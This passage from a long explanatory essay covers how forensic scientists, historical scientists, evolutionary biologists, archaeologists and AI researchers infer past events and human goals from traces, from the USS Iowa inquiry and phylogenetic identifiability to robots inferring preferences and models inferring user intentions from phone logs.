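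The House Armed Services Committee asked for outside opinions, and the American Psychological Association organised a review by 12 psychologists, which Poythress, Otto and colleagues (1993) describe in *APA's Expert Panel in the Congressional Review of the USS Iowa Incident*. In *An Empirical Study of the Reports of APA's Peer Review Panel*, Otto, Poythress and colleagues (1993) analysed the reports of all 14 experts who advised the committee and counted 11 as critical of the Navy's and FBI's conclusions. The experts' own judgements varied a great deal, and they agreed only on broad categories. Experts with the same material should reach similar answers if the procedure is reliable, so this is a reason to distrust the method as well as the FBI's use of it. Otto and colleagues add that nobody had established whether such reconstructions are accurate.

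According to a GAO summary, the FBI's analysis indicated that a crew member was capable of making and using the device, but many people are capable of acts they never commit. Even a troubled state of mind would have been weak evidence unless it was much rarer among sailors who don't sabotage their ships than among those who do. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the House report called the case against Hartwig "only a hypothesis, and a tenuous one".

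In October 1991 Admiral Frank Kelso, by then head of the Navy, said there was no "clear and convincing proof" against Hartwig and offered his family "sincere regrets". He also said that the Navy had found no evidence of a deliberate act but could not establish a plausible accidental cause. After two years and $25 million, the official cause was unknown. Some evidence that might have settled the question was gone, because the crew had thrown wreckage overboard and removed bodies without accurately recording where they lay.

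### What the examiner already knows

In both the Lime Street and Iowa inquiries, people interpreted physical traces while knowing who the suspect was and why he might have done it. Such knowledge can change what an expert sees, an effect called contextual bias.

In 2006, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron tested whether context could change the judgments of five experienced fingerprint examiners. Each examiner received a pair of prints that they had judged to be a match in a real case about five years earlier. A colleague falsely said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, then told the examiner to ignore that and judge the prints alone. Three examiners now decided that the prints came from different people, one couldn't tell, and one again judged them a match.

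Five people are too few to estimate how common the effect is, and examiners sometimes change their minds without any prompting. In a follow-up by Dror and Charlton, six examiners each re-judged eight pairs from their own past cases. Half the pairs came with a misleading story, such as a confession, and the other half served as a control. The examiners changed 4 of the 24 judgements that came with a story and 2 of the 24 that came without one. The difference is small, but the two unprompted reversals are also troubling.

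Bias matters even when the background information is true. Suppose an examiner is unsure about a print, hears that the suspect has confessed, and reports a match. The jury treats the match and the confession as separate pieces of evidence, even though the confession partly led to the match. If the confession was false, the match will still seem to confirm it.

The usual remedy is to control the order in which examiners learn things. In sequential unmasking, an examiner describes the trace from the scene before seeing the suspect's sample, and records any later change of mind. A case manager who knows the full case passes on only what the task requires, so a fingerprint examiner isn't told about a confession.

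Activity-level work is harder to shield from case information, because a scientist can't estimate how much glass should remain on a jacket without knowing when the window broke and what the suspect says he was doing. Fire investigators need to know which doors were open. One solution, which Cook, Evett and colleagues recommended in another 1998 paper, is for the scientist to write down what each account predicts before seeing the laboratory results, so that the scientist can't adjust the predictions to fit. Scientists don't need to know about a restraining order or an insurance policy to do any of this.

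### Rules for reporting, and doubts about the numbers

A guideline that European forensic institutes agreed on in 2015 requires experts evaluating findings to compare at least two rival propositions. The expert reports how probable the findings are under each proposition and leaves the probability of the propositions themselves to the court. In its 2020 recommendations, a commission of the International Society for Forensic Genetics warned scientists never to use a likelihood ratio for the source of DNA to answer a question about how the DNA got there, the mistake made in Anderson's case.

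ISO 21043, an international standard for forensic science, now covers the process from the crime scene to the final report. Its parts on analysis, interpretation and reporting appeared in 2025. The standard separates investigative opinions, which suggest explanations for the findings, from evaluative opinions, which weigh how strongly the findings support one stated explanation over another. The Navy's theory of a chemical device was reasonable as an investigative opinion, but the Navy presented it as an evaluative one.

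Critics object that many of the numbers are little better than guesses. In the 2010 case *R v T*, the Court of Appeal in London ruled that an expert on shoe marks should not have used a likelihood ratio without firm statistics. The expert had calculated the ratio from rough figures on shoe sales but told the jury only that there was "moderate" support for a match. Many forensic statisticians replied that removing the formula would leave the same rough judgement in place and make it harder to challenge. They had a point, since the defence can do little to question the word "moderate" without the sales figures behind it.

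In 2017, Steven Lund and Hari Iyer of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology raised a deeper objection. They argued that a likelihood ratio is personal to the expert who calculates it, because it depends on that expert's assumptions, and that probability theory gives jurors no reason to adopt it as their own. They wanted experts to show how much the ratio changes under other reasonable assumptions. In the window example, if the probability of finding the glass on a passer-by could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.1, the ratio could be anywhere from 60 to 3. The glass would still favour the prosecution, but reporting only "15" would suggest far too much precision. If the range included values on both sides of 1, the expert should say that the glass doesn't help.

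Defenders of the ratio accept the need to disclose assumptions, but most still favour a single figure, which they regard as the expert's best judgement after accounting for uncertainty. Jurors may also misread numbers, for example by taking a ratio of 15 to mean that guilt is 15 times as likely as innocence. But Kristy Martire and colleagues found in 2013 that people sometimes took a verbal statement of weak support for guilt as evidence of innocence, and made this mistake less often with numbers.

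### Who decides what someone intended?

Courts usually infer intent from circumstances, such as threats, preparations, the choice of weapon and attempts to hide what happened. Under a 1967 law in England and Wales, juries must consider all the evidence and need not conclude that people intended a result just because it was a natural and probable result of their actions. A scientist may be able to say that somebody poured gasoline in three rooms, but the jury decides what that person meant to do.

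American federal courts make this division explicit by barring experts in criminal trials from giving an opinion on whether the defendant had the state of mind that the crime requires. In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), a woman caught driving methamphetamine across the Mexican border said she hadn't known it was in the car. The Supreme Court allowed an agent to testify that most couriers do know, because he had not said whether she did. Three justices dissented, arguing that the jury would naturally apply the statement to her. In terms of Bayes' rule, the agent supplied a prior for couriers in general, but no evidence that distinguished this driver from couriers who don't know.

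## Are some questions about the past unanswerable?

Historical scientists can leave a question open indefinitely, unlike a criminal court, which has to reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor. But they still have to decide whether the question deserves more work, because another season of digging might settle it, or the evidence might be permanently lost. Philosophers disagree about how often such evidence is permanently lost.

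### Why the past leaves so many traces

In 2000 Henry Gee, an editor at the journal Nature, wrote that historical hypotheses "can never be tested by experiment, and so they are unscientific". In *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, the philosopher Cleland (2002) replied that historical scientists test hypotheses differently. They propose several explanations for puzzling traces, then search for a "smoking gun", which she defines as a trace that clearly makes one of the available explanations the best account of everything found so far.

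Cleland expects smoking guns to be fairly common because of what the philosopher David Lewis called the asymmetry of overdetermination. An event usually has many scattered effects, and a few of them are often enough to show that it happened. Suppose a baseball breaks a bedroom window. A handful of glass from the carpet would show that the window broke, and so would a handful from the flower bed. To hide the accident, someone would have to remove each trace separately, because sweeping up the glass leaves the ball under the bed.

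Knowing only part of a cause isn't enough to infer its effect. A short circuit may start a house fire, but nobody could infer the fire from the short circuit alone, because a fire also needs something flammable and no working sprinklers. Cleland thinks this explains why experimenters, who reason from causes to effects, spend so much time controlling other conditions, while historical scientists spend theirs looking for more traces.

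Cleland's main example is the extinction of the dinosaurs. Before 1980, the suggested causes included disease, climate change, volcanoes and an asteroid. Luis and Walter Alvarez then reported that a thin layer of rock from the time of the extinction contained about 10 parts per billion of the metal iridium, compared with a normal level of about 0.3. Only volcanoes or an asteroid could plausibly have put so much there. Other researchers found that the same layer contained a kind of shocked quartz known only from impact craters and the sites of nuclear explosions. Most geologists accepted the impact before anyone had identified the crater. Cleland argues that they would have had excellent grounds for accepting it even without the iridium, because the layer also contains glass droplets and huge amounts of soot.

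These traces established that an asteroid had hit the Earth, but not that it had killed the dinosaurs. Palaeontologists wanted evidence that the extinctions were sudden and worldwide. Much of the evidence they found came from ammonites, shelled sea animals with a far better fossil record than dinosaurs.

Cleland accepts that traces fade, that some events may leave none, and that later work can overturn a smoking gun. One of her own examples has since become doubtful. She cited growing support for the idea that an asteroid caused an even larger extinction, at the end of the Permian period about 252 million years ago. Part of the evidence was gas, apparently from space, trapped inside carbon molecules. Another laboratory failed to find the gas, and most geologists now blame volcanic eruptions in Siberia.

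### Many traces and still no answer

The philosopher Turner (2005), in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science*, objected that Cleland's conclusion doesn't follow from the asymmetry. An event can leave plenty of traces, none of which help us choose between rival hypotheses about it. If two brothers were playing in the garden, the broken glass proves that the window broke but not which brother hit the ball.

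Turner also argues that local underdetermination is more widespread in historical science than in experimental science. An experimenter who can't choose between two hypotheses can often create a situation in which they predict different results. A historical scientist has to hope that a suitable trace has survived, and may have good reason to think that none has. The theories that connect traces with their causes often explain how traces disappear too. Taphonomy explains why the spongy ends of bones were so scarce at Makapansgat. Geologists know that the ocean floor sinks back into the Earth's interior and that very little of it is more than about 200 million years old. If an asteroid had hit the deep ocean at the end of the Permian, they wouldn't expect to find its crater.

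Predictions about what will never be known can also fail. Turner once predicted that scientists would probably never work out the colours of dinosaurs. Researchers then found melanosomes, microscopic structures that hold pigment, in fossil feathers. In living birds, melanosome shape varies with colour, and in 2010 one team inferred that the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx* had a tail with reddish-brown and white stripes. Turner conceded in 2016 that his prediction had failed, but denied that the case mattered much to the wider dispute. His denial is reasonable, since one success can't show how often such evidence turns up. But the case does show that knowing how one kind of trace decays isn't enough to rule out an answer, because a different kind of trace may provide it.

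Some questions about the past could never have a smoking gun, a single trace that settles them. Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, gives the example of the "Lilliput effect", in which animals found just after a mass extinction tend to be smaller than those found before it. No single fossil could establish this, because it is a pattern across thousands of specimens. Losing any one fossil hardly matters, but if fossils of small animals were preserved better in some layers than in others, the pattern could be false.

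### Working with few traces

In *Hot-Blooded Gluttons*, Currie argues that philosophers who concentrate on surviving traces overlook another source of evidence. Past events depended on one another, so knowing about one can help rule out possibilities for another. For example, geologists think that ice covered most or all of the Earth more than 600 million years ago. The ancestors of later animals must have survived this, which suggests that the freeze was incomplete. Climate simulations have shown that a belt of open water could have remained near the equator.

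Currie's most detailed case concerns sauropods, the giant long-necked dinosaurs. Their bone structure suggests that they grew extremely fast, with the biggest going from about 5 kilograms to 50,000 in around 20 years. Cold-blooded animals don't seem able to grow at that rate, so sauropods were probably warm-blooded, at least while they were young. But warm-blooded animals need a lot of food. A five-tonne elephant spends about 16 hours a day eating, and a sauropod could weigh ten times as much.

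Sauropods could have managed this if they ate very efficiently. A long neck would have let them reach plants without moving their enormous bodies. They also swallowed food without chewing, so they didn't need a large head to hold specialised teeth like a mammal's, and a small head is easier to carry on a long neck. The two hypotheses support each other, because evidence of warm blood makes efficient feeding more likely and evidence of efficient feeding removes an objection to warm blood.

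This kind of support can easily become circular. If warm blood were the only reason to believe in efficient feeding, using efficient feeding as further evidence of warm blood would count the evidence from fast-growing bones twice. Currie's example avoids this because some of the evidence about feeding has nothing to do with growth. Researchers have studied fossil dung, and they have fermented living relatives of Jurassic plants to estimate how nourishing the Jurassic plants were.

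Wylie and Chapman (2015), in *Material evidence*, describe a recurring quarrel between archaeologists who doubt that remains can reveal much about human activities and those who blame the methods instead. In the 1950s M. A. Smith called inferring activities from remains "a hopeless task". The philosopher Alison Wylie has long emphasised independent lines of evidence, and she and Chapman propose studying how archaeologists actually reason, including how they check one source against a very different one. The Tucson Garbage Project, which began in the early 1970s, sorted household rubbish and often found that people's consumption differed sharply from what surveys reported. Rubbish can serve as a check on surveys because understating one's drinking to an interviewer doesn't change the number of bottles in the bin.

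Suppose two findings each favour one hypothesis over another by 5 to 1. If they are independent under both hypotheses, together they favour it by 25 to 1. If the second merely repeats the first, the ratio is still 5 to 1. Using two laboratories or two techniques doesn't guarantee independence, because the findings may share a source of error:

- Ten pieces of charcoal from a hearth may all come from one old beam. Their radiocarbon dates will agree with one another, but they may all be centuries older than the fire.
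- Researchers use tree rings to convert radiocarbon measurements into calendar years. A mistake in the tree-ring record could therefore affect a radiocarbon date and a tree-ring date in the same way.

### Different histories, same tree

In these cases, whether better evidence might turn up is a matter of judgement. But a proof shows that a certain kind of evidence will never be enough to answer one question in evolutionary biology.

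Biologists often estimate how quickly species formed and died out from a timetree, a family tree of living species with a date at each branching point. Louca and Pennell proved in *Extant timetrees are consistent with a myriad of diversification histories* (2020) that for any history of these rates, infinitely many others are just as likely to produce any given timetree. Their proof covers models in which the rates can change over time but are the same for every species alive at a given moment.

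The tree does fix the value of this expression at each time:

λ − μ + (1/λ)(dλ/dτ)

Here λ is the speciation rate, the average number of new species that each existing species produces per million years, and μ is the extinction rate, the corresponding rate at which species die out. Time, τ, is measured backward from the present. The derivative dλ/dτ is how fast the speciation rate changes as τ increases, and dividing it by λ gives the proportional change. If the speciation rate is constant, the last term is zero and the expression equals the speciation rate minus the extinction rate.

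The tree also fixes today's speciation rate multiplied by the fraction of living species that the tree includes. Suppose it includes all of them, and compare two invented histories:

| | Steady history | No-extinction history |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction rate, μ | always 0.2 | always 0 |
| Speciation rate, λ, in the distant past | 0.3 | about 0.1 |
| λ ten million years ago | 0.3 | about 0.13 |
| λ today | 0.3 | 0.3 |

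In the steady history, the expression is always 0.3 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.1. In the other, λ falls going back in time, so the last term is negative. Today that term is −0.2, which gives 0.3 − 0 − 0.2 = 0.1. Ten million years ago it was about −0.03, which gives 0.13 − 0 − 0.03 = 0.1. The same holds at every other time if λ = 0.1 ÷ (1 − ⅔e^(−0.1τ)). Both histories therefore fit any timetree equally well, although species constantly died out in one and none ever did in the other.

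They fit equally well because a tree of living species shows a branching only if both branches have living descendants. In the steady history, only about a third of the lineages that existed in the distant past have any today, so only about 0.1 of the 0.3 new species per million years appear in the tree. Recent species have had little time to die out, so nearly all appear. The tree looks exactly as it would if the missing species had never formed and speciation had sped up.

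To construct another history that fits, someone can choose almost any pattern of extinction and solve the equation for the speciation rate. In one set of simulations by Louca and Pennell, the same tree was compatible with a mass extinction, with a temporary drop in speciation at around the same time, and with a mass extinction at a completely different time. (Similarly, many reward functions, which are numerical descriptions of what someone wants, can fit the same behaviour.)

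Adding more living species doesn't help distinguish between the matching histories. Any given tree is equally probable under all of them, so the likelihood ratio between any two is exactly 1, whether the tree has a hundred species or a million. A larger tree gives a better estimate of the 0.1, but all the matching histories share that value. When Louca and Pennell fitted common models to a simulated tree of a million species, the models reproduced its growth almost perfectly but got the rates badly wrong. They also found two histories with opposite trends that fitted a real tree of 79,874 seed plants equally well.

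### Replies to the proof

One response is to allow fewer possible histories. Legried and Terhorst (2022), in *A class of identifiable phylogenetic birth–death models*, considered rates that stay constant for a while and then jump. If each rate has at most K constant stretches, and biologists know what fraction of living species is in the tree, more than 8K branching points are enough to make the rates identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would single out one answer.

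Legried and Terhorst also replaced the smooth curves in Louca and Pennell's simulated histories with 50 small steps, which made the histories distinguishable in principle. But they acknowledge that no realistic amount of data could distinguish a smooth curve from its stepped version. The tree gives a single answer only because the researcher has assumed that rates change in steps. This solves the problem if biologists have evidence for such steps, but not if they assumed steps for convenience, because the answer then depends on that assumption.

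In *Studying speciation and extinction dynamics from phylogenies* (2022), Morlon, Robin and Hartig defended such assumptions. Biologists normally compare a few hypotheses that they have reasons to take seriously, such as that speciation slows as species fill the available niches. They would never have considered most of the alternatives that Louca and Pennell constructed. Morlon and colleagues admit that it is still unclear whether the hypothesis that fits best will usually be the one closest to the truth.

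They also suggest preferring the simplest history that fits. That doesn't clearly settle the invented example, because a history with constant rates is simple, but so is one with no extinction. We can reject the no-extinction history only by using evidence from outside the tree, namely fossils showing that species die out.

Fossils can help with the rates too, because they include lineages that left no living descendants. Truman, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *The Fossilised Birth-Death Model is Identifiable*, proved that a model that includes both fossils and living species can have a unique answer. But many groups of organisms have left few fossils.

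DNA might provide another way to detect the missing branchings. Dieselhorst and Stadler (2026) proved in *Information on hidden birth events restores identifiability in phylodynamic inference* that the rates become identifiable if mutations accumulate when species split. In the invented steady history, a surviving lineage in the distant past would have gone through about four hidden splits every ten million years, each producing another species with no descendants today. In the no-extinction history, there would be no hidden splits. If every split added mutations, the lineage's DNA would carry extra mutations from the hidden ones. But if mutations build up only with time, as most models assume, DNA from living species contains no record of the hidden splits. The method therefore depends on whether splitting adds mutations in the group being studied.

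Biologists can also ask questions that have the same answer in every matching history. If they know what fraction of living species the tree includes, they can estimate today's speciation rate, which is 0.3 in both invented histories. If the value of the expression changed in the past, speciation, extinction or both must have changed too, even if the tree can't show which. Kopperud, Magee and Höhna (2023), in *Rapidly changing speciation and extinction rates can be inferred*, examined sets of matching histories and found that most histories in a set shared strong trends. Rates that appeared constant or gently changing were less reliable. Answers shared across matching histories are less detailed than a full history of both rates, but they depend less on which assumptions a biologist chose.

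### Processes that erase information

Louca and Pennell's result concerns evidence missing from one kind of data, but some processes gradually erase the evidence itself. Elliott Sober and the mathematician Mike Steel studied this in models where a trait changes at random from one state to another and the next change depends only on the present state. In many such models, the present state holds less information about the starting state as time passes.

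Suppose a trait has two forms, A and B, and a lineage has a 1% chance of switching between them every thousand years. A living species has form A. If its ancestor lived 10,000 years ago, this evidence favours an ancestor with form A by about 10 to 1. For an ancestor 100,000 years ago the ratio is about 1.3, and for one 500,000 years ago it is below 1.0001. Examining the species more carefully wouldn't change these ratios. Other descendants of the same ancestor would add information, but much less if they separated from this species only recently.

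Sober and Steel found that some evolutionary processes destroy information about the past faster than others. Selection can do so quickly by pushing different lineages towards the same useful form. Sharks and dolphins are both streamlined, but we can infer little from this about their common ancestor's shape, because fast swimmers tend to become streamlined whatever shape their ancestors had. A fossil of the common ancestor could still show its shape.

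### Choosing questions that the record can answer

An unanswered question about the past may therefore be in one of three positions:

| Position | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet decided | More or better evidence of the present kind could favour one answer | Whether *Homo naledi* dug a pit at Rising Star, since much of the soil is still unexcavated |
| Undecidable from this kind of evidence | The rival answers predict the same results, however much of this evidence there is | Past extinction rates, from a tree of living species and no further assumptions |
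| Lost | No surviving trace of any kind could distinguish the answers | Which tune somebody first played on the Hohle Fels flute |

Confusing these positions can misdirect research. Biologists may keep adding living species to an evolutionary tree for years if they think past extinction rates are merely undecided, or never look for fossils if they think the rates are lost.

Researchers can sometimes prove that one kind of evidence will never decide a question. Showing that the answer is lost is much harder, because nobody can list every kind of trace that might exist. Anyone who says the evidence is gone should explain what destroyed it and expect to be wrong occasionally, as Turner was about dinosaur colours.

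Archaeologists can also avoid some of these problems by choosing different questions. In his 2019 book *The Quality of the Archaeological Record*, Charles Perreault argued that they often borrow questions from researchers who study living people over days or years. But many archaeological layers mix what people left over decades or centuries. If a layer took 300 years to build up, its bones can't show how a family coped with one bad winter. Even simple comparisons between layers can mislead, because a layer that took 300 years to form will probably contain more types of tool than one that took 30, even if people had the same variety of tools at any one time.

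Perreault wants archaeologists to ask questions on the same scale as their evidence. Ten layers that each span 300 years could show whether people gradually came to eat more fish, if the bones survived equally well throughout. An anthropologist who spent a career in one village could not observe a change that took 3,000 years.

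## How do AI systems infer human goals from traces?

When archaeologists lack the evidence to answer a question, they can choose one they can answer. People who build household robots and digital assistants have less freedom because they usually need to know what the user wants. Researchers have tried to infer this from the state of a room, recordings of taps and clicks, and days of screenshots.

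Some of this work uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function (a numerical description of what it wants) from its behaviour or the results of that behaviour. Researchers usually give the algorithm a recording of somebody doing a task. In the version closest to archaeology, they give it only the scene that the person left behind.

### Reading a room

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical robot entering a room that Alice has been using. Alice tells it to go to the purple door but forgets to mention the vase in its path. A robot that follows only this instruction will smash the vase. But the fragile vase is still intact after Alice has been walking around the room, so she has probably been avoiding it. People tend to arrange the places they use to suit themselves, so a robot can use the state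 of a room to infer preferences that nobody thought to mention.

The algorithm describes each state of the room by its features, such as the number of broken vases or whether Alice is standing on a carpet. Her reward is a weighted sum of these features:

reward = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

A negative weight on broken vases means Alice wants to avoid breaking them. The algorithm has to work out the weights from a single state.

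To do this, it assumes that Alice is approximately rational. The probability that she takes an action is proportional to e^Q, where Q is roughly the total reward she can expect afterwards. If one action is worth 1 unit more than another, she is about 2.7 times as likely to take it, and if it is worth 5 units more, about 150 times. She therefore avoids most large mistakes but chooses almost at random between options of nearly equal value.

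The algorithm then adds up every past that could have led to the present state:

p(state | weights) = Σ over pasts ending in that state [ p(past | weights) ]

The cookie-crumb model used the same kind of sum, but with a short list of possible goals instead of weights. The algorithm that uses weights adjusts them in small steps to make the observed state as probable as possible. At each step, it compares the pasts that fit the room with Alice's expected behavior under the current weights. If vases break less often in those pasts than expected, it lowers the weight on broken vases.

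Suppose Alice can cross a room by two equally short routes, one of which goes through a vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, it has a 1/2 chance of surviving each crossing. If she cares a lot, it will almost certainly survive. An intact vase is therefore 2-to-1 evidence that she cares after one crossing, and 32-to-1 evidence after five. If neither route goes near the vase, finding it intact is no evidence either way, however often she crosses.

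A robot that used only the inferred weights would tend to do nothing, because the room as Alice left it is likely to get the highest possible score. Shah and colleagues therefore add these weights to a reward for doing what the robot is told, such as reaching the purple door.

### Vases, trains, apples and batteries

The researchers tested the algorithm in small simulated rooms made of grid squares. In each room they decided what Alice wanted, left some of it out of the instruction, and checked whether the robot made up for the omission. They compared the algorithm with two cautious rules that ignore Alice's past. One penalises any change to the room's features, and the other penalises actions that can't be undone, such as breaking things.

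When the vase stood near Alice's route, the robot walked around it. The algorithm also gave carpets a small positive weight, because most routes to her door crossed one. It treated a by-product of going to the door as something Alice wanted, which is the sort of mistake Gould and Lewontin warned biologists about. The weight fell to almost nothing when the researchers left out Alice's starting point, because the calculation then included many more routes.

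Another room had a toy train that ran along a track by itself and would break if the robot stepped on it. The algorithm gave broken trains a negative weight but gave the train's position no weight, because the train would have moved whatever Alice wanted. Its model of how the room changes on its own made this distinction possible by serving as a null model. Under the rule against change, the robot immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays in place.

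In the apple room, the robot had no instruction. The room contained three apple trees and a basket that had been empty and now held two apples. The algorithm gave apples in the basket a positive weight, and the robot began to harvest. Neither cautious rule could produce this behaviour, because both can only discourage a robot from acting.

In the battery room, a robot did the right thing for partly the wrong reason. A toy train would stop unless somebody gave it a new battery every ten steps. The train was running, and only one of the two spare batteries was left. Alice might have wanted the train to run, or she might have wanted fewer batteries lying around. Putting a battery in the train does both, so the state of the room gives little evidence of which she wanted. The algorithm gave some weight to each goal, and the robot kept the train running because that satisfied both. In a house with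 a rubbish bin, the same weights might lead it to throw the spare batteries away.

The algorithm failed when the vase was far from Alice's route but on the robot's. Alice had never had a reason to go near the vase, so its survival was no evidence of what she wanted. The algorithm therefore gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked through the vase. Both cautious rules prevented this. The robot also avoided the vase when the researchers withheld Alice's starting point, but only because the algorithm then considered journeys she had never made, on which she would have had to go around the vase.

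The algorithm also needs an estimate of how long Alice has been in the room. If the estimate is too short, almost any goal could explain the few actions she had time for. If it is too long, the algorithm still infers what to avoid but underestimates how much she valued what she was working towards. Two apples would be a good harvest for a few minutes, but after a whole day they would suggest that she didn't much care about apples. Archaeologists have the same problem when they don't know how long a layer took to form.

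This algorithm models most of the steps between an intention and the evidence found later: how wants lead to actions, how actions change the room, and how the room changes afterwards, which can include the loss of traces. But the researchers supplied the rules by which the room changes and chose the features by hand, and the robot sees the whole room perfectly. An archaeologist in the same position would have a complete theory of taphonomy, a list of everything the occupants might have cared about, and a fully excavated site. Shah and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic and present the work as a proof of concept. They also point out that the algorithm would miss some things people want, such as oxygen in the air, because no human action put them there.

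### Running the past backwards

Adding up every possible past is feasible only in a tiny world. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the full sum with a sample in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*. They trained neural networks to guess which action had just happened and what the state had been before it. By repeating these guesses, the algorithm works backwards from the observed state to a plausible past. It then simulates forwards from the start of that past, using the current reward weights, and compares the two simulations. If the current weights imply that Alice wants to break the vase, but the vase is intact in the observed state, it will end up broken in the forward simulation and intact in the backward one. The algorithm then lowers the weight on broken vases.

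Another network learned the features from practice data, so the researchers no longer had to choose them, but they still had to supply a simulator of the environment.

The main tests used simulated bodies in a physics program, including a two-legged "cheetah" that can run. The behaviour came from an expert program that the researchers had trained on a task, not from a human. They then tested whether the algorithm could recover the task from one moment of that behaviour. The data for that moment included the speed of every joint as well as its position, so it was more informative than a photograph.

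| Task, inferred from one state | Expert's score | Deep version | Staying close to the observed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |

Except for the expert's scores, the figures are averages of only three runs, and some of the runs varied enormously. The last column shows a much simpler method, which treats the observed state as the goal and rewards the cheetah for staying close to it. Davidson called this assumption the finished artefact fallacy, but here it often worked better than reconstructing the past. A cheetah in the middle of a run already has the speed and posture of running, so it keeps running if it stays close to that state. The simple method failed with the pendulum and with a trick in which the cheetah balances on its front leg. The deep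 version learned that trick fairly well from one state, but it needed 50 states to copy a jump closely, probably because one moment in mid-air could belong to many different jumps.

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a messy room doesn't show how tidy its owner wants it to be, because he may have been too busy to clean. Their algorithm also assumes that one person produced the whole state. Most real rooms reflect the actions of several people who have to work around each other, so the result may not be what any of them wanted.

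### Naming the task behind the taps

Recordings of activity on phones and computers capture people's actions in order, so researchers don't have to reconstruct the sequence. They still have to infer what the actions were for, and they now often use large language models to do this. These models have no explicit list of goals and no formula for how a goal leads to an action. They generate a sentence about the goal directly from the trace, based on what they learned in training.

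In *Small Models, Big Results*, Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025) wanted to infer a user's goal with models small enough to run on a phone, so that private data wouldn't have to leave it. They split the work into two stages. First, a model looks at each screen and action, along with the ones just before and after, and summarises what was on the screen and what the user did. Then another model reads all the summaries and writes one sentence about what the user was trying to do.

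The first model kept adding guesses about the user's purpose, which could mislead the second. The researchers solved this by giving the first model a separate space for "speculative intent" and deleting what it wrote there. Sequential unmasking is a similar precaution for fingerprint examiners.

They also found that the second model learned to invent plausible details. Its training examples paired summaries with full task descriptions, and some descriptions included details that the summaries had missed. The researchers therefore removed from each description anything that the summaries didn't support.

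The test recordings came from two existing collections in which people carried out assigned tasks on websites or Android phones. To score a model, a program splits the assigned task, which serves as the correct answer, and the model's sentence into separate facts. Suppose the task was to book a flight to Los Angeles on Friday, and the model wrote "book a morning flight to Los Angeles". Two of the model's three facts are right, so its precision is 2/3. Its sentence included two of the task's three facts, so its recall is also 2/3. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is then 0.67.

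On the website recordings, the two-stage method raised a small Gemini model's F1 from 0.66 to 0.75, slightly above a much larger model's 0.73. On the phone recordings, the small model reached 0.63 with this method, about the same as the larger model. The first stage lost 16% of the true facts, and the second lost 18% of those that remained.

When researchers set the task, they know the purpose behind the trace, as archaeologists do only in actualistic studies. But the task can include things that left no trace. If someone is told to delete all the emails from a certain sender and there are none, the recording shows them looking for messages and then stopping, and no model could tell that they meant to delete anything. The small model's score rose from 0.60 to 0.70 when its answers were compared with experts' own descriptions of 100 phone recordings instead of the set tasks, so some of its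 apparent errors were faults in the reference answers. But the experts were interpreting recordings too, so the higher score partly measures how far the model agrees with other interpreters.

People don't fully agree either. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work in which human descriptions of the same recording matched only 80% of the time for websites and 76% for phones. Someone who picks a flight may have chosen it for its price or its departure time, and the tap would be the same in both cases. Set tasks avoid the further question of why somebody wanted to fly, because the participants weren't planning real trips and made each tap because a researcher had asked them to.

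### Asking people at the time

*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) got closer to everyday intentions. It used phone logs that a manufacturer had collected from 90 volunteers in March and April 2024. Whenever the phone detected a switch between apps, the volunteer wrote a short statement of what they were trying to do, and these statements serve as the correct answers. Only 13,149 of the benchmark's 72,511 intentions came from the volunteers. Language models wrote the others, and a program carried them out on simulated phones. All the test data came from real people.

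A model has to divide a continuous stream of actions into separate intentions and then describe each one. General-purpose models did badly at dividing the stream. Gemini 1.5 Pro placed 69% of the divisions correctly, and GPT-4o placed 20%. After training on the benchmark, two small models placed 100% correctly.

A perfect score is limited evidence that a model can infer intentions. The volunteers wrote their statements when they switched apps, so most of the divisions probably fall at those switches, and a model could do well just by learning that rule. But an intention can continue across several apps, as when someone planning a trip uses a map, a browser and a messaging app. The test also used later records from people whose earlier records were in the training data.

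The descriptions were much less accurate. To score them, a program converts the model's sentence and the volunteer's into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how similar the lists are. Identical sentences score 1. The best trained model averaged 0.50, compared with 0.32 for the best untrained one. These scores measure similarity, not the share of correct answers, and they are hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated intentions from the same app would score. When the researchers examined 100 correctly divided recordings, they found that most low scores came from descriptions that were too general or left out details. For example, a model might write "order a coffee" when the volunteer had written "order a no-ice latte".

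Wrong guesses matter more when a system acts on them. In another test, the system had to predict what a volunteer would want next and then do it on a phone. It completed at most 23% of these tasks. The same phone-operating program completed 48% when it was given the volunteer's own intention instead of a prediction.

Much stronger models have since replaced the untrained ones in this comparison, so the scores probably understate what is possible now. Other benchmarks from the same year cover messier activity. *GUIDE* (2026) tests eight models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on inferring what users intend and what help they need from videos of open-ended software work. *PIRA-Bench* (2026) has 100 sequences of screenshots in which several tasks overlap and some of the activity is deliberate noise. These sequences resemble mixed archaeological deposits. Each comes with three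 user profiles, which give a model reason to start from different priors.

Developers also instruct models not to read too much into a trace. For example, the goal-inference prompt in *TeleTune* (2026) instructs the model to reconstruct the request behind a session in workplace software, using only details that the actions support. Because the sessions were successful, the model doesn't have to infer intentions that users failed to carry out. The screen-reading prompt in *Deep Personalization* (2026) instructs the model to make an observation based on visible evidence, then infer only the user's immediate goal.

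All these systems focus on the first half of the chain, from intention to action. They are designed on the assumption that the device recorded every relevant action and that the recording survived. This is reasonable in a test built from complete recordings, but less so in everyday life, where a person may take some of the relevant actions on a second phone.

### From screenshots to statements about a person

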